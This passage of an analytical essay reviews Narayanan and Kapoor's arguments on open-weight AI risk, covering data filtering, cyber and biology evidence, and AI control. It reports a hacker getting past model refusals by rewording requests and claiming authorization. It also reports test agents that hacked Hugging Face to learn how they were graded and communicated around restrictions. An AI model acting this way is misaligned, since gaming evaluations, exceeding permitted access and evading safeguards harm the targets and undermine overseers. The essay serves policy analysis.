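They propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would narrow the gap between the two, since many people use open models through hosting companies. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that monitoring is harder on general cloud services. A hosting rule would also miss anyone who runs a model at home.

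### Defenses where the attack lands

Since no rule reaches everyone, Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the protection at the point of attack. Their examples are mostly from the 2023 brief, with a few additions, such as training staff to recognize phishing and labeling automated accounts on social media. These defenses work against both human-written and AI-written messages, and an attacker can't get around them by choosing a different model.

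For software, the defense is to find and patch flaws before attackers find them, and AI helps with this. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if developers train models to refuse to look for flaws, defenders lose a useful tool while capable attackers train their own models.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defenses "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, because any image or video might now be AI-generated, everyone has to learn not to treat realism as proof of authenticity, and they expect dozens of adaptations like this. They think developers morally should bear some of the burden, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but they see no legal tool that would make them do so.

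This complicates the case for acting downstream. A mail filter may be more effective than a refusal, but the developer pays for the refusal and other people pay for the filter. A policy based only on effectiveness could give developers too little reason to prevent harm they could prevent cheaply.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor turned these arguments into a general policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people can and should keep under control. They favor resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever harm occurs. Besides technical defenses, this includes protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and requiring reports of harmful incidents.

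They reject the alternative of nonproliferation, such as requiring licenses to build powerful models or banning the release of weights. They argue that it can't work for long, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think it creates single points of failure. If only a few companies have capable models, many products depend on each one and share its flaws, just as many computers shared the Microsoft Windows flaws that let worms spread in the 2000s. If the weights then leak, a society that relied on restricting access is unprepared.

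They repeat the phishing argument with a longer attack, in which someone scans social media, picks targets, writes the messages and then exploits accounts with stolen passwords. They write that none of these tasks is inherently malicious, and that the purpose is visible only in the attacker's own code, which connects them. This is convincing for the first three steps but not for the last, since breaking into accounts with stolen passwords is recognizably an attack.

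One way to address missing context is to give the model more information, such as a user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because it breaks the security principle that a system should have access only to what it needs, and because it gives attackers more personal data to steal.

The case against nonproliferation is strongest for capabilities that many people can already obtain. It is weaker for new capabilities, because even a brief restriction on access can allow some time to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that relying on restrictions draws attention away from sturdier defenses. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how governments and companies behave, and a government could restrict access and build those defenses at the same time. They also concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed,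 and they recommend promoting them cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Can developers leave out the dangerous knowledge?

In 2023, Narayanan and colleagues remarked in passing that interventions during a model's initial training might be more robust than later ones, but might also make the model less useful for legitimate purposes. Researchers have since tested this by filtering the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. If that works, every copy of the weights will include the safeguard.

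O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran the most detailed early test in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A program searched the training documents for a list of biological terms and accepted more than 90% of the documents without further checks. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. Another version used a small AI model to identify harmless documents among the rest and keep them for the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

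The researchers tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On a version that didn't show the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

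The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training withstood. This supports the 2023 guess about robustness, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. They suggest that collecting good training material might be the harder part for an attacker. The public test and its accompanying documents, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to produce.

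A filtered model can still use information it is given. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood every attack. They note that the model probably adds little if a user can find the passage with a search engine, which is the marginal-risk argument.

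Filtering also does not seem to work for toxic language, a problem that refusal training had largely solved. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Filtering does not help against phishing either, because marketers use the same ability to write persuasive emails.

Later work has produced larger effects in smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens about it instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better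 as models grew. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training. In a model with 1 billion weights, undoing this took over 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone, though stronger suppression also did some damage to what the model was meant to retain.

In October 2026, however, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered models' advantage could disappear or reverse under conditions that the original tests had not covered. They also proved mathematically that a model that lacks information will not necessarily be slow to learn it. Each run lasted only 293 training updates, so the results don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps, but the paper still shows that the earlier result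 is not a guarantee.

The 2023 remark about the drawbacks of filtering is partly right. Filtering has done little measurable damage to unrelated abilities, but a model that lacks information about a dangerous branch of virology is less useful to people who work in it legitimately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could give trusted users the missing information through a separate database. An open developer can't restrict access in this way.

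In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor include "forgetting" techniques, which remove dual-use capabilities, among the nonproliferation measures that they say mostly weaken resilience. They don't mention filtering there, but the same objection would presumably apply, since defenders would lose the knowledge too.

Some developers have already accepted that trade for open models trained on biological data. Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard for these models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other eukaryotes. At the time, no one had tested how well such filtering resists tampering in biological models.

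## Have the school's judgments held up since 2024?

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a 2024 paper with 25 authors, based its risk assessment on the models of the time and stated its assumptions. Cybersecurity has been the hardest test of those assumptions.

### The low rating for hacking

Kapoor and colleagues gave their low rating to one kind of misuse, the automated search for vulnerabilities, or software flaws that an attacker can use. Attackers already had tools for this, such as "fuzzing" programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. They also had an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything.

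In early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open models. Closed models didn't look much safer. Their developers can watch for misuse, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary security work, which also involves looking for flaws. The authors expected automated analysis to favor defenders, who have better access to the systems they protect.

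The rating depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on improving models not dramatically shifting the balance between attack and defense. It was also narrow, and the authors wrote that creating malware, for example, needs a separate analysis. The rating did not cover writing exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to break into a system, which is the focus of much of the worry in 2026. Evidence about exploits therefore can't directly refute the rating, but it does undermine the claim that the paper shows open models add little cyber risk in general.

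### A head start that came from restricting access

Defenders did get the best tools first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model generally. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

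The first assumption held for a while because a company limited who could use its model. That is a form of nonproliferation, which Kapoor and Narayanan think can't work for long.

By 2026 public institutes were measuring how far open models trail closed ones, as NTIA had proposed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), identified GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model of June 2026. On short hacking tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On attacks against simulated networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for the open models of January to September 2025.

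In July, AISI and its US counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. In tests on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

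Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published these findings, competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in the comparison. Barry gives a more detached estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. A lag of that size puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before the Mythos announcement. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may therefore not be equally good at building exploits, even though both can do it.

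### When a published fix shows attackers the way in

The school counts finding and patching software flaws among its main downstream defenses, but Epoch AI's researchers showed in October that patching can help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and anyone can study the fix during this "patch gap" to find the flaw.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used public fixes to build a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. Once a user loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, adds that the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26 and took the model 12 to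 48 hours each time. In every case the model also needed an unpublished flaw, which it found itself, to break out of the sealed-off process in which Firefox displays pages. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, after Epoch reported it. A similar attack on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

This weakens the assumption about the balance between attack and defense, because attackers can now study a fix before many users receive it. The obvious remedies are still downstream, though. Epoch recommends that developers deliver updates sooner and avoid fixing several flaws at once when an attacker could chain them.

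The experiment also stops short of a real attack. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and had played down their cyber risks, points out that a criminal would still have to get Firefox users to visit the malicious page. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had been released openly in April. Lambert mostly stands by the claim but is "nervous about it" after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". Lambert thinks "fine" may understate how expensive and turbulent the period ahead will be for the software industry.

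### What attackers actually did

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defense within months. For a while the change was visible mainly in defense. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On November 3 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still described a similar gap between patching and attacks. Its head, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

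Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC explained that attackers were taking software built for authorized security testing and running it on cheap open models, or on closed models reached through illegal resellers. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. The tools worked faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but were also noisy and easy to detect. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

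That is close to what the school would have predicted. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) draws the same policy conclusion as the school. It argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into tightening security, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

But attacks that good practice could have prevented still do harm when nobody prevents them. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November announcement, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to AI that finds long-standing weaknesses, and calls for urgent investment. This bears directly on the second assumption of 2024. Big software makers did invest, as the record patching shows, but many organizations that run their software did not keep up.

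The third assumption is also in doubt. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defensive systems. The agency went further in December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it was responding to two AI models having solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which had no deliberately planted flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

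The school was therefore right about where to put the defenses but too optimistic that the defenders would keep pace. Its critics can fairly say that a policy of open release and downstream defense needs the defense as much as the release.

### How much of this came from open models?

None of these figures isolates the marginal risk of open models. The NCSC did not say how many of the attacks used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones. AI-assisted attacks can also rise without an equal rise in total attacks, since some of the attackers would have attacked without AI.

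The evidence suggests that open models add little to what closed ones allow in routine hacking. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Investigators from OALABS Research obtained the hacker's files, which showed more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively and insisted that the work was authorized. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model lacks the context to recognize misuse. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with an open model on a local computer.

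Even here, the open models cost less to run. AISI put the cost of a long run on its simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.5, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. The savings would matter to a criminal who tries thousands of targets.

Open release probably adds more risk for the kind of exploits Mythos can build. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and the safeguards on its Claude models held in Fasano and colleagues' tests, so an attacker could not simply switch to a closed model for the same help. The added risk then depends mostly on timing, because closed models had the capability first and open release gave it to everyone else some months later.

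Defenders gain from that too. In July, the AI platform Hugging Face used open models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's models, The Decoder reported.

### Biological weapons

The 2024 paper cited two early studies on biology, one from RAND and one from OpenAI. In the RAND study, teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some without, and experts judged how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, on how to produce a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

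Later trials have had different results depending on what they measured. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet. That summer the research organization Active Site ran a larger trial in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

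Together, these results support the paper's remark that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. They are weaker evidence of safety, because the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and so few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could have missed a real benefit.

The trials also compare AI with no AI, but for open release the comparison between open and closed models matters more. If language models give novices no help in the laboratory, it hardly matters whether the weights are public. If they start to help, a closed developer can refuse or cut off suspicious users, so the marginal risk of an open model could rise quickly from almost nothing.

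### Intimate imagery

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) was the 2024 paper's clearest case of added risk, and Kapoor and colleagues had less hope for new laws than for a crackdown on specially tailored models. Part of such a crackdown came in May 2025, when pressure from payment companies led CivitAI to ban content depicting real people. The same month, the US adopted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated images. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

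Both measures work downstream of the model, and neither reaches someone who already has the model files and shares the results privately. The paper's prediction that misuse of existing models would continue therefore still looks sound.

Closed models compare less favorably with open ones than they did in 2024. In January 2026, an international outcry arose because users of the social network X were getting its chatbot Grok, a closed service, to produce sexualized images of real women and of children. The 2024 paper said that closed developers can enforce limits on such images, but Grok's developer, xAI, had not enforced adequate ones.

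A lapse like this makes open models look better by comparison, but developers still have more control over closed ones. Under pressure from regulators, xAI tightened what Grok would produce for all its users at once, which nobody can do with an image generator that people run at home.

### Agents that attacked without a malicious user

The marginal-risk framework begins by identifying who would misuse a model, but an incident in July 2026 involved no misuser. Hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was being graded. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions. A closed developer was running all of these models in-house, so neither the choice between open and closed release nor a filter on users' requests would have made any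 difference.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree with security professionals that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions, and write that known methods of AI control would have prevented the attack. AI control means limiting what agents can do, whatever they are trying to do. When the NCSC's Chismon wrote, models from four companies had reached real systems during tests. Martin notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

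But Kapoor and Narayanan regard control as an unsolved problem. They want research on controlling more capable agents, practical tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They think an extra dollar spent on control is likely to achieve more than one spent on alignment.

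Many safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment. They worry that agents will learn to reason covertly as they improve, and that incidents will then become more common and more damaging. If they are right, control also gets harder, because it depends partly on people noticing what an agent is doing. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that people discovered the misbehavior while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They take this as support for their view that AI progress is continuous enough to give warning. It is some support, but the known incidents would not include those in which an agent hid its traces well enough to avoid discovery.

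Control is also limited for open models, because a developer can confine agents that run on its own computers but not copies that other people have downloaded. If a careless user runs an open agent without confining it, society has only the same downstream defenses it has against a criminal.

In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. In December 2023 their newsletter had called the evidence on cyber risk "overstated". They now think it plausible that agents will upset the balance between attack and defense, and write that "urgent action is warranted".

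### Where the authors stand now

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They say they are working on protections other than alignment and nonproliferation because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favor "a broad portfolio of defenses", of which alignment is only one part, and say that resilience must become central.

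Most of the school's position has stayed the same since 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan still doubt that anyone can keep capable models from people who would misuse them, and still want most of the protection to be outside the model. Their estimate of the danger has changed much more, at least for cyberattacks. They also now say more explicitly that AI could transform society, and the three authors grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

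Bommasani, who led the 2024 paper with Kapoor, has now put his name to a position that Kapoor and Narayanan had previously taken in their own essays. The paper's other 22 authors have not.

The three authors also call resilience "the most neglected component today". That is a reason to work on it, but it fits poorly with the low cyber rating of 2024, which was based on the assumption that defenders would invest in resilience.
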